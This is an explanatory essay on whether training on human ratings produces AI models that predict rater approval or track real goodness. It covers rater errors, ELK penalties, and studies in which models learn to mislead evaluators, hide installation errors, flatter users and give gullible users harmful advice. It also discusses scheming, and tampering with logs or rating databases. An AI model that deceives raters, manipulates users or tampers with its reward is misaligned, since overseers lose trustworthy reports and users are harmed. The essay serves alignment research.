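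If one way of behaving in training earns a pattern the most influence, the best-adapted member of each family behaves that way. These members all take the same actions and get the same rewards, so training selects for them equally. The graph therefore explains why these motivations do well, but we can't use it to predict which of them training will produce, just as the odds formula left a tie earlier. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) analyzes a similar situation formally. It assumes that the agent learns one goal from the set of all goals consistent with the training rewards. It then proves, for a particular setting, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation.

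Behavior alone can't determine which of these models training produces. A single goal that applies to every task might have an advantage over a kludge because every task reinforces it. But the goal "get a high score" is little help in writing a billing system, so a model that adopts it still has to learn nearly everything the kludge learns. Training may also disfavor schemers because of their extra reasoning. *3 levels of threat obfuscation* gives the example of a model that developers reward for getting cookies. A model that wants cookies for their own sake thinks "I'm trying to get cookies". A scheming model has to remember its real aim, notice that people are in control and conclude each time that it should get cookies. Training might remove this extra reasoning because it never changes the outcome. The same essay quotes a rough guess by Paul Christiano, made without careful thought, that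 there is a 25% chance this kind of scheming becomes a major problem early enough that today's researchers must deal with it. He gave a 25% chance that it becomes a problem only later, and a 50% chance that it never does, either because simple precautions suffice or because the concern was mistaken.

A goodness-tracking motive also has a place in the graph. If raters can see whether each customer paid once, that outcome helps cause their approval, and a pattern that aims at the outcome gains as much influence as one that aims at approval. The double charge breaks this connection because work that charges customers twice can still look good to raters. Redwood Research mentions inoculation prompting, which may let developers repair some of the damage. The training instructions openly ask for the exploit, so a model can collect the reward while doing what the developers told it to do.

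Selection also may not produce the best-adapted motives, because an update can strengthen only patterns that the AI has tried, and an early success may keep it from trying others. Mallen later added a larger qualification, which is that his model leaves out what an AI concludes when it reflects on its own motives. He says this reflection might be the dominant influence on them. He also expects motives to change through something like culture once AI systems have better memory and communicate more with one another. Much of what people want comes from the culture they grew up in, and an account of what survived in the ancestral environment would miss it. A reward-seeker that reflects might find that its goal gives no clear guidance once it controls its own reward. If it also has even a weak long-term goal, Redwood Research suggests that this goal may prevail, since wanting reward in the current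 episode gives an AI little reason to preserve that desire for later.

### If raters never erred

If raters judged every output correctly, including everything the policy tried during training, Cotra's third premise would fail, and so would her reason for expecting updates to push against honesty. Cotra accepts this, writing that honest behavior can match the training game only if training contains no situation in which Alex could realize that dishonesty or manipulation would earn more reward. She adds that the result would be a tie, which leaves open what Alex will learn. She suspects the training game would still be more likely, but she doesn't defend that claim.

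*3 levels of threat obfuscation* supports this argument with the intuition that doing what people treat as intended seems vaguely simpler than doing what they intended. This is weak evidence, because the first phrase may sound simpler in English, but a network that follows it still has to work out what a correct rater would accept. For a fifty-line program, that means working out whether the program works as intended.

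The reward could also be wrong even if every rater were perfect. In her *Appendices*, Cotra lists ways a model could obtain reward without changing anyone's judgment, such as editing the logs that evaluators read or altering the rating website so that a thumbs-down enters the database as a thumbs-up. She considers such attacks more speculative than flattery because a model caught attempting one would be heavily penalized. But as long as any of them remains possible, a model can still get less reward by being honest.

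If the scoring machinery were secure as well, the premise about situational awareness would still hold, since a model can understand how it is scored whether or not the scores contain mistakes. Reward-seekers and schemers would remain possible outcomes, and they would behave the same as an honest model in training. But Cotra's main reply to people who expect honesty to win would no longer apply. She says they are betting that gradient descent will miss reward in one particular, convenient way. To take that bet seriously, she would want researchers to predict such failures repeatedly, for example that a model rewarded for approaching red objects will approach purple ones instead. With perfect grading, an honest model misses no reward, so people can expect honesty without assuming that gradient descent will fail.

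## What systematic rater errors do to the choice

Raters make mistakes, and the effect of these mistakes on the two rules depends on whether a model can predict them. Suppose the coding assistant's raters mislabel 1% of programs by clicking the wrong button. These errors are random, so a model that predicts the raters can't foresee them any better than a model that tracks which programs work. Both rules miss the same labels, so the odds between them stay the same.

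Now suppose the raters misjudge 1% of programs because they always overlook faults in how a program handles repeated payment requests. As Christiano pointed out, only the rule that predicts approval matches all the labels when the raters make a systematic error like this.

Whether an error counts as random also depends on the model's inputs. If raters get careless at the end of a shift, their mistakes look random when the inputs are only the programs, but become predictable once the data include the time of day.

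### Why the best predictor runs through the rater

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a general version of this argument in Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an entry in an online encyclopedia. He imagines one person putting objects on a pedestal in front of an AI system's webcam. Another person presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. The system should learn from her labels what a strawberry is, so that it can later put one on the pedestal itself. Each label comes at the end of a chain of causes:

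strawberry on the pedestal → she sees it → she judges that it is a strawberry → she presses the button

The developers want the system to learn about the start of this chain, but they give it only the button presses. Concepts from later in the chain tend to fit the labels better because they also reflect errors made along the way. The rater's judgment, for example, depends both on whether a strawberry is there and on any mistake she makes in identifying it. If a plastic strawberry fools her, "things she takes for strawberries" predicts the label better than "strawberries". If she accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry, even her judgment fails to explain the label. The most accurate concept is "whatever makes the button go down", because it covers both kinds of error.

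The system can't correct this by experimenting. If it puts a plastic strawberry on the pedestal to test whether it counts, she presses the button and confirms the wrong hypothesis. The problem may also appear late, because a system that knows nothing about her psychology may first learn the intended concept and find the better-fitting one only when it becomes more capable. Developers could forbid explanations that involve the person, but Arbital warns that a very complicated description of the object might then replace them by listing exactly the properties that fool her.

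Yudkowsky returned to the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", and that the best explanation of their answers must therefore predict the errors too. A system that perfectly learned and maximized their ratings would look for cases that people overrate, and he thinks this would be fatal.

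The word "perfectly" matters here because, elsewhere in the same list, Yudkowsky argues that training hard on an exact loss function doesn't produce a system that pursues that loss function. His point about raters concerns which rule the data favor, not whether training finds that rule.

### What a thousand wrong labels are worth

The strength of the evidence is easy to calculate in an idealized case. Suppose raters label 100,000 programs as working or faulty and mislabel 1% of them, and the mislabeled programs all share some recognizable feature. Each rule assigns a probability to each possible label. Its loss on a program is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the label the raters chose, measured in nats.

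The goodness-tracking rule knows which programs work. It also knows that raters are wrong 1% of the time, but not where. The best it can do is to be calibrated, which here means giving the correct verdict a probability of 99% every time. Its average loss is then:

−0.99 × ln 0.99 − 0.01 × ln 0.01 ≈ 0.056 nats per label

Over 100,000 labels this comes to about 5,600 nats, or roughly 8,100 bits (a bit is about 0.693 nats). The approval-predicting rule predicts every mistake, so it loses nothing. In the odds formula, the fraction that was exactly 1 for perfect raters is therefore about 2⁸¹⁰⁰. If the errors were random, the approval-predicting rule would also lose 5,600 nats, and the fraction would be 1 again.

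If each extra bit needed to specify a rule halves its odds, as Christiano assumes, the approval-predicting rule could take 8,000 more bits to specify than the goodness-tracking rule and still be more likely. With twice as many labels, it could take 16,000 more.

The saving is smaller if the model can only partly predict the errors. Suppose the 1,000 mistakes all fall within a recognizable group of 2,000 programs, but the model can't predict which half the raters will get wrong. The approval-predicting rule then loses one bit on each of these 2,000 programs, and its saving falls to about 6,100 bits. A calibrated goodness-tracking rule loses only about 18 bits to a single slip among 100,000 labels, so adding a rule about banana peels that takes 50 bits to specify would not save bits overall if the slip never recurred. Yudkowsky's example therefore works only if the peels keep turning up.

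The calculation assumes that the goodness-tracking rule is correct about the truth in every case, that the approval-predicting rule predicts exactly where raters go wrong, and that each label counts as separate evidence. Most importantly, it assumes that something adds up the loss over all the labels and weighs it against the complexity of each rule, as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would.

Gradient training doesn't do this. Each update follows the slope of the loss on the current batch, where the rules differ by an average of 0.056 nats per label however many labels the developers have collected. A network that already tracks goodness does badly on only one label in a hundred. It might remove that loss by adding a learned exception for repeated payments to the honest rule, which would save the same 8,100 bits without predicting approval anywhere else. Training may also stop before the network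 learns even the exception. The 8,100 bits therefore measure how strongly the data favor predicting the mistakes, whichever way the network does it, and training may not respond to evidence of that size.

### When the policy has to find the error

In the calculation, the raters judge a fixed set of programs, so every wrong label enters the loss. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the programs, so a wrong verdict matters only if the policy tries an output that raters would overrate. Suppose it makes 30,000 attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing such an output, the chance of at least one is about 95%. If each has a one in a million chance, the policy will probably never produce one, in which case the raters' error has no effect on it.

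Once the policy finds an overrated output, the error can grow. The high score makes similar outputs more likely, and those get rewarded too. A 1% loss of performance would be a reasonable estimate for a 1% error rate if the mix of outputs stayed fixed, but training moves the policy towards the outputs that raters overrate. Random errors don't build up this way, because an output that gets a lucky score once will usually get an ordinary score the next time.

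Training can concentrate a policy's errors in raters' blind spots even if the policy doesn't look for those blind spots. A coding assistant, for example, writes some bugs simply because programming is hard. Training makes the bugs that raters notice rarer, so raters miss a growing share of those that remain.

### Raters who see only part of what happens

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a result about raters who see only part of what happened when a policy acted. The raters form a belief about what happened and rate the policy by how good they believe the result was. The difference between what happened and what the raters believe happened is the same as the difference between *t*, what is truly present, and *b*, what the person believes is present.

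Let *V* be the average true value of what a policy does, and *R* the average value as raters see it. Let *O* be the average amount by which they overestimate the value, counting zero when they don't, and let *U* be the corresponding average underestimate. Then, for any policy:

*R* = *V* + *O* − *U*

If no policy is both best rated and truly best, the best-rated policy has a higher *R* and a lower *V* than the truly best one. By the equation, its *O* − *U* must also be higher, so it has a higher *O*, a lower *U*, or both.

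Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy raises both *O* and *R*, so that it looks better partly because raters overestimate it more. They call it overjustification when a policy lowers both *U* and *V*, giving up real value to correct the raters' doubts. A policy that is optimal for the ratings but not for the true goal must do at least one of these. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that comparisons are unlimited, and that the policy maximizes the learned reward, which real training only approximates.

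In their examples, an agent installs software and the rater reads a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. When the log doesn't mention a package, the rater doesn't know whether the agent skipped the installation or tried it, failed and hid the error. If the rater isn't suspicious enough, the policy learns to hide errors. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message, and the rater suspects that the agent did nothing. The policy then learns to produce a long log, even though the rater would prefer not to read it.

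Lang and colleagues show that correcting for what raters can't see can fail even if developers know exactly what the raters believed. In the example with hidden errors, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the hiding command. Developers can therefore infer only the average value of these two outcomes from the feedback, and a reward function that assigns an enormous value to one of them can still fit the feedback perfectly. Ordinary training learned the wrong policy in four small simulations. Training with the correction learned the right one in three of them, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

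The theorem doesn't imply that the policy understands the rater. Emmons, one of the paper's researchers, says in Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that the team deliberately defined deception without making any claim about the agent's internal reasoning. A policy that learns by trial and error to hide error messages counts as deceptive even if nothing in its network represents a person reading the log.

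### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training could make wrong outputs harder for people to detect. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve difficult problems. The researchers then hired people to check the outputs without telling them which version of the model had produced each one. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each, and the 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes for each and could run tests.

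For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they had too few human evaluations to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that people typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. In all three setups, training raised approval but barely changed how often the outputs were correct.

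| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they hadn't become lazier.

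In a control run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for outputs that were actually correct. Accuracy improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. People's tendency to approve wrong outputs increased much less than with the flawed rewards. On the reading task, this was partly because the reward did not encourage convincing explanations, so evaluators often said they were unsure. The comparison suggests that errors in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the models more misleading.

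The reading results are weaker than they first looked. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the passage. The policy received only its opening, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The policy could therefore rarely learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not have distinguished right answers from wrong ones anyway. When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and gave the full passage to both the policy and the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

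They ran this corrected experiment in only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the tests with people. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted to a forum, the original researchers reply that cutting off long inputs is common in practice. They had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to imitate people who lack the time to read it. Even so, the reading experiment shows what happens when a grader can't check the answer at all, so it provides little evidence about graders who usually can. The critique casts less doubt on the programming result. The critics found shortened inputs there too, in roughly a third of cases, but would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

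None of this requires the policy to model the rater. No person judged programs during training, so the programming policy learned only that passing two easy tests earned a reward. Code that works on simple inputs will also pass most simple tests an evaluator thinks of. To show that a policy was predicting its evaluators, an experiment would have to change the evaluators and test whether the policy adapts without further training.

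### Users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, came closer to such a test. They trained a chatbot on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they updated the chatbot using the highest-rated conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated as bad ones. The chatbot was almost entirely safe at first but learned harmful behavior within a few rounds. For example, when a booking failed and the user couldn't see the error message, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

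In another experiment, most users rewarded good advice about their personal problems, but some, whom the researchers called gameable, rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behavior. The chatbot also saw notes about each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful advice while treating the others appropriately. In one example, a chef shouts at his staff and his wife. The chatbot offers to help him control his anger when the notes describe him as independent, but tells him that his staff and family are to blame when the notes describe him as gullible.

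The notes make the error systematic. If the chatbot couldn't tell users apart, it would have to treat everyone alike, and good advice would score higher because 98% of users reward it. Once it can identify the other 2%, it can get high scores from both groups.

This chatbot adapts to the person rating it, but it may have learned only to respond to a cue. In follow-up tests where half the users were gameable, the chatbot learned similar behavior when arbitrary traits identified those users. It therefore doesn't need to understand why a gullible person might reward bad advice, because any trait that reliably identifies such people is enough. Williams and colleagues also let models reason privately in writing before answering. Some of this reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but more often the models produced strained justifications for whatever training had rewarded.

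The obvious precautions worked poorly. Harmful behavior persisted even when up to 75% of the training data came from standard safety datasets. When another AI model removed harmful conversations from the data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

OpenAI had a related problem with real users. In April 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of release because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it thought this and other changes had weakened the signal that previously kept flattery in check. Since several things changed at once, the episode doesn't show how much the user ratings contributed. It also doesn't show whether the model was predicting what each user wanted to hear or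 had become more agreeable with everyone.

Feedback from users may also be worse than feedback from paid raters. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people, but they doubt that the study by Wen and colleagues shows much about ordinary training with paid raters.

### Where approval and goodness agree

One objection to the whole argument is that many of the things people most want from an AI system never conflict with approval. Raters reliably mark down an assistant that threatens them, deletes their files or helps someone torture an animal. A motive such as "don't hurt people" therefore increases reward from early in training and rarely reduces it. The raters' failure to notice double charges does little to weaken that motive. On this view, systematic errors would leave a model with mostly decent motives and some bad habits in the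 areas where raters go wrong, which is much less alarming than a model motivated only by its score.

The usual answer is that small conflicts between approval and goodness may be very common. On almost any complex task, a policy might score slightly higher by playing down a weakness in its work or telling raters what they want to hear. Training would then push against honesty in nearly every episode, even if it never pushed towards cruelty. Where there is no conflict, good behavior also fits both rules, since a model may avoid cruelty because it is wrong or because raters dislike it.

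How much the errors matter therefore depends partly on how often a less honest output would have scored higher in ordinary training. The experiments on misleading answers and gameable users don't measure that frequency. Williams and colleagues simulated users who reward bad advice. Wen and colleagues meant their setup to be realistic, but the graders in their training runs either never saw the passage or ran only two easy tests.

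## Which rule is simpler, faster or easier to learn

If raters never make a mistake, the inductive bias of gradient training determines whether the model learns to predict approval or track goodness. People often describe that bias as a preference for simple rules, but they use "simple" in at least four senses.

A rule may take few bits to describe, or it may need little computation for each answer. These two properties can conflict. For example, "try every key until the text makes sense" is a very short description of how to break a cipher, but carrying it out may take impractically long. A rule may also need few new parts because the network already contains most of the machinery, or it may depend on a feature that the network quickly learns, during training, to extract from its internal activity.

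Gradient training probably has some bias towards rules that are simpler, faster or easier to learn. Developers often use weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, or early stopping, which ends training before the network fits every detail. Christiano and colleagues say both could favor rules with short descriptions. A bias towards speed is less obvious, since a network of fixed size does about the same arithmetic for every word it writes, whatever rule it follows. But its number of layers limits how many steps it can do in sequence, so some slow rules won't fit.

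### How long each rule takes to describe

In their report on eliciting latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would lead training to the direct translator, which puts the predictor's picture of the SmartVault into human terms, and away from the human simulator. The reporter would learn by minimizing

loss on the questions + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Both reporters have the same loss on error-free data, so training should find the one with the lower penalty. They considered five penalties and found a counterexample to each. An inductive bias acts like a penalty that nobody chose, so the counterexamples also describe conditions in which ordinary training might find the simulator.

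Penalizing complexity seems at first to favor the translator, which needs only a procedure for finding each human concept in the predictor. The simulator needs the concepts and all the relationships between them that a person uses in reasoning. Developers could widen this difference in complexity by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as which locations contain diamonds, because a translator would then need procedures for only a few concepts while a simulator would still need the whole human model.

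The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's length depends only on the human model, so it stays the same however large the predictor becomes. The translator has to convert the predictor's concepts into human ones, and there is no obvious limit to how much the two can differ. If the predictor represents the world as rigid bodies, finding the people in a room is fairly easy. It gets progressively harder if the predictor represents the world as molecules, atoms or fields.

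Some invented numbers illustrate how this works. Suppose the simulator always takes 10,000 bits, and the translator takes 2,000 bits for each layer of abstraction between the predictor's concepts and human ones. With *n* layers:

translator's length − simulator's length = 2,000*n* − 10,000

The translator and the simulator are equally long at five layers. If each extra bit halves the odds, as in Christiano's earlier example, the translator is 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the simulator at three layers, and the reverse is true at seven. A vague sense that honesty or predicting people is simpler is therefore weak evidence without an estimate of *n*. A model could also pass this crossover point as it grows, which is one way timing could matter.

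Christiano and colleagues concede that the layers of physics aren't a realistic example, and that nobody could add layers forever because the physical world has finite complexity. They give a more exact example using the Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die according to how many of their neighbors are alive. They imagine people in this world who see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. These people explain what they see in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally, while the predictor keeps track of individual cells.

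To find an object, the translator must store its exact pattern of cells, so the translator's length grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The simulator stores how the objects behave, and that description grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the translator can become longer than the simulator. It can also become slower, because it must check every cell in a pattern, while the people's reasoning uses only coarse totals.

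### Penalties on computation

A penalty on computation time looks more promising if the translator can just look up answers, because the simulator must run human inference to answer even one question. But in a predictor with ten trillion nodes, looking up an answer could mean reading a great many of them. The simulator would then be faster if its own work stayed constant as the predictor grew.

The simulator's work may not stay constant, because making the best possible inference from the evidence can require solving very hard problems. The predictor has already done that kind of work to make its predictions, and the translator can reuse the results. The translator's advantage might even grow with the size of the predictor.

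But the penalty works only if the training questions include inference problems that are hard for the simulator and easy for the translator. If the problems are easy, the simulator again needs a roughly constant amount of computation. If they involve breaking a cipher, the predictor can't solve them either, and both reporters fail. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a clever dataset that gives the translator a large enough advantage, and they considered this counterexample much more hopeful than the one about complexity.

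Another penalty relies on the order in which the predictor computes things. The simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, while the translator can use facts computed earlier. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen that rips hours later. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip. Developers could therefore penalize the reporter for all the computation behind the activations it reads. They would also have to penalize the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could avoid the penalty by reading only the inputs and recomputing everything else.

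In the counterexample, a robber tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the tampering has succeeded, the owner will believe the diamond is safe whether or not the robber goes on to steal it. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that the owner will think so. It may use real translation in most cases and still give the wrong answer when the robber takes the diamond.

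### Penalties that compare predictors or answers

The translator is specific to one predictor. It might check whether node 38 equals node 187, which would be meaningless in a different network. The simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it works with many predictors. This suggests a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with. The penalty also makes sense because a good translator contains a lot of information about the predictor, so the two together might take fewer bits to describe than the predictor and the simulator.

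A bad reporter could get around this by storing a description of its predictor, making a spot check before each answer, and giving a nonsense answer if the check fails. It would then work with only one predictor. The check adds many bits to the reporter if the predictor takes many bits to describe. But a model of physics may consist of a few laws applied to an enormous number of atoms, which makes it short to describe and still very hard to translate. Christiano and colleagues note that the predictor must also describe the starting arrangement of the atoms, including those that make up people. They doubt that this is enough to make the penalty work, but don't consider the question completely settled.

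The last penalty applies when answers to different inputs are inconsistent. Suppose the vault's actions sometimes have a property that looks innocent but helps to corrupt the camera, such as repeatedly reading one place in memory. When this property is present, the video shows a safe diamond about half the time. The predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the vault stopping the thief, while the owner would assign 1% to each.

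Whenever it does, the simulator reasons as the owner would and considers tampering and a real rescue equally likely. Over many cases, it therefore reports each about 25% of the time and almost never reports both. If the two reports were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. The translator reports the predictor's probabilities of 49% and 1%, with no such negative correlation. Penalizing that correlation would therefore count against the simulator, even if each of its answers looked reasonable alone.

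A more elaborate simulator could learn what the checks test and adjust its answers. It would need to find where the owner's model makes bad predictions. A model twice the size of the owner's might reveal enough of these errors, so the simulator might not have to run the full predictor many times. If the predictor is a trillion times larger, this would take a tiny fraction of the computation. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight", and they think some consistency check may well give the translator a large advantage.

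### The randomizing reporter

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* groups most of them into families, each with its own counterexample.

One family of proposals rewards reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. This is meant to favor the translator, because only its answers differ between a safe diamond and a theft that looks identical on camera.

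A bad reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed. It works out what probability a person who watched the video would give each possibility, then uses the seed to pick one according to those probabilities. In the earlier example, where the person was 99.9% sure that the diamond was in the room, this reporter would say it was missing about one time in a thousand, whether or not it was. If the simulator is much shorter and faster than the translator, it would still be so with this random choice added.

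Random answers are useless to anyone who needs information, so other entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI system with some task. But a reporter can pass information to that system through its choice of words. If developers prevent this, the reporter may be able to encode information in made-up answers to questions people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes to proposals that blocked the simpler codes, because the remaining counterexample also requires the pessimistic assumption that a reporter can easily hide information in plausible stories.

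Another proposal penalizes sudden changes in the answers. Suppose a thief makes ten attempts, putting a screen in front of the camera a little faster each time, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. The translator's answers hardly change between the ninth attempt and the tenth, while the simulator switches from reporting a theft to reporting a safe diamond. The penalty would distinguish the two if similar situations always produced similar internal states. But a predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences, where adding the word "not" is a small change that greatly alters the meaning, and then the translator's answers would change suddenly too.

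Developers could also look inside the reporter for machinery that predicts people. But a simulator can take a scrambled form that gives the same answers and doesn't help build any other model of human behavior. The scrambled version is longer than the plain one but can still be shorter than a translator.

Most of these counterexamples assume a predictor so large or so unfamiliar that translating it is harder than modeling a person, so they are weak evidence about what training will usually do. Christiano and colleagues became more hopeful over time. They first thought the core of the problem was finding any loss function that favors the translator, but came to think that several of their techniques could handle the simplest version of the counterexample. If they had to act at short notice, they would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties and treat a plan as suspicious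 if any reporter indicated tampering.

### What a language model already contains

A language model can build either rule from what it has already learned. As Christiano argued, an approval-predicting rule can reuse the machinery a network already has for predicting people. Suppose reuse cuts the simulator in the toy comparison from 10,000 bits to 1,000. The translator is then shorter only if the gap between the network's concepts and human ones is less than half a layer.

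Reuse also shortens the translator. Predicting text often requires facts about the world, and a language model learns many of these facts through human words. In an online discussion of the billing change, for example, the first programmer might call it fine and the fifth might find the double charge. Representing both the fault and which programmers have noticed it helps a model predict this discussion. If the model already connects the fault to the words "charges the customer twice", the translator may need to add very little to give an honest answer. If it needed only 200 new bits, it would be shorter than the simulator, even with the simulator reduced to 1,000.

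Which rule is easier to learn depends on how much each adds to a network that already contains both kinds of machinery, so the fact that language models are good at predicting people doesn't show that approval is the easier rule. The approval-predicting rule must also pick out the right person to predict. The model has learned to imitate beginners, experts and cranks, and a competent programmer with half an hour is only one of the people it could predict.

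The translator's advantage could shrink as models improve. Christiano and colleagues think language models may mostly use the same concepts as people, but that some of the models' reasoning may have no short explanation. They expect this could get worse as models reach and surpass human ability. Of these considerations, reuse probably has the largest effect on a real language model, because it can remove most of the extra complexity or computation that either rule needs, but it is uncertain which rule it favors.

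ARC nevertheless set aside the reuse of human-predicting machinery, which it calls weight-sharing, because a reporter can also model people on its own. Christiano and colleagues accept that some sharing is almost inevitable if the predictor and the reporter train together. But a method that stops a reporter from building its own model of a person must rely on something other than simplicity, and would probably work against a borrowed model too. The case without sharing is therefore harder, and it is also more general because it applies to predictors that contain no model of people.

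They also doubted that having people inside the predictor would help the translator. For example, under the penalty that lets the dictionary help describe the predictor, the simulator describes the human part as well as the translator does, and in fewer bits.

This is a good reason to choose which problem to work on first, but it isn't evidence that sharing has little effect on what training finds. Elsewhere in the report, Christiano and colleagues warn developers against speeding up a reporter's learning by letting it share parameters with the predictor, because this could bias the reporter toward imitating people.

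### Features that are easy to extract

Researchers can measure how easily training picks up a feature, which makes claims about this kind of simplicity less speculative. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews. A prompt might begin with a score out of ten. They rewarded the model for a positive continuation if the score was above six and for a negative one otherwise.

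The score was the target feature, which determined the reward. The researchers also added a spurious feature, the word "review" after the score. In some training runs, this word appeared exactly when the score was above six, so a model could earn full reward by following either feature. In these runs the two features matched perfectly, as approval and goodness do when every rating is correct. The researchers repeated the experiment with other pairs of features.

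They measured how extractable a feature was by training a classifier to detect it and calculating how many bits it would take to send the classifier and the correct labels to someone who had only the prompts. A feature that a classifier learns quickly takes few bits. They then tested the trained models on prompts that contained one feature without the other. When the training data couldn't separate the target feature from the spurious one, models tended to follow whichever was easier to extract.

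Cruz and colleagues also varied how many training prompts contained the spurious feature alone, which gave the model evidence against relying on it. With the most extractable target, the model needed no such prompts in training to do well on later prompts of this kind. They had to make up 1% of the training data for a target of intermediate difficulty, 5% for the score, and 50% for the hardest target, which involved counting spaces.

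The model often failed to learn the intended rule from these prompts. In most tasks, it still did badly on prompts that had the target feature without the spurious one, which it had never seen in training. It may have learned that the spurious feature alone earned no reward for positive text, without learning what did earn it. A coding assistant could likewise learn to distrust tidy code in the kinds of program where raters had found hidden faults, but still trust it everywhere else.

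The result is reasonable evidence that reinforcement learning can favor features that are easy to read from a pretrained network, but it is weak evidence about whether models learn to predict approval or track goodness. Scores, single words and spaces are much simpler than a program's correctness or a rater's opinion of it, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. The researchers also tested only one pair of features at a time and excluded runs in which the model failed to learn the basic task.

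Researchers could use this method to compare how many bits it takes to extract "this program works" and "a rater would approve this program" from a coding model. They would need programs for which the two answers differ and an expert knows the truth. They would also need to measure the pretrained network, before human feedback had altered it. If one feature turned out to be far easier to extract, that would be better evidence than an argument about which rule sounds simpler.

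### Counting the possible rules

Another argument counts the rules that fit the data. Carlsmith discusses a version about scheming, in which a great many long-term goals would give a model a reason to behave well in training, so if training finds a goal that produces good behavior, it may well be one of these. The same reasoning seems to favor approval over goodness, because there are many approval-predicting rules and, on this way of counting, only one goodness-tracking rule. An approval-predicting rule could predict the approval of a rater with twenty minutes, a rater with an hour, a panel of three or a rater with better tools, and all of these rules agree on the cases every rater can check.

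The main objection is that the number of rules says nothing about their probability unless someone can defend an assumption about how likely training is to produce each one. Suppose approval-predicting rules come in 1,024 versions. Picking out one version takes 10 extra bits, so if each bit halves the odds, each version is 1,024 times less likely than a rule that doesn't need those bits. The total for all the versions is then

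1,024 × 2⁻¹⁰ = 1

times the probability of a single rule without the extra bits. The advantage in numbers has disappeared.

Trained networks generalize far better than they would if training were equally likely to find every rule that fits their data. Equal odds would favor nonsense even more strongly than approval, because the reporter that says "banana" in one untested year has a counterpart for every other untested year and every other word.

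A serious counting argument would have to count networks instead of descriptions in English. This means estimating how many parameter settings produce each rule, and how likely gradient updates are to reach those settings from the pretrained model, which brings back the questions about length, speed, reuse and extractability. Even if the extra versions required no bits to specify, a thousandfold advantage in numbers is worth only about 10 bits, while a single layer of abstraction in the toy comparison takes 2,000.

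## Rules that lie between approval and goodness

A model trained on correct feedback could learn many rules besides predicting a hurried rater everywhere or tracking goodness everywhere. These other rules fit the feedback just as well, and some would be much safer to rely on than others.

More time and information bring *b*, what a rater believes about an output, closer to *t*, what is really there, so approval turns into goodness by degrees. Three rules differ only in how far this has gone:

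- This rater now: choose what the rater would prefer after the half-hour that training allowed. This is the approval-predicting rule.
- This rater after an hour: choose what the same rater would prefer after an hour of checking with the same tools.
- A fully informed rater: choose what the rater would prefer knowing every relevant fact and what follows from it. Then *b* equals *t*, so this is the goodness-tracking rule, if goodness is nothing more than informed approval.

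Other rules change the grader, or treat some cases differently from others:

- The reward model: choose what the network trained on raters' choices scores highest, even where no rater would agree with the score.
- Honesty with exceptions: do what is good, except on a learned list of topics where raters regularly err. On those, do what they would approve.
- Honesty where checking is possible: do what is good if somebody could check the output, and otherwise do whatever takes least effort.
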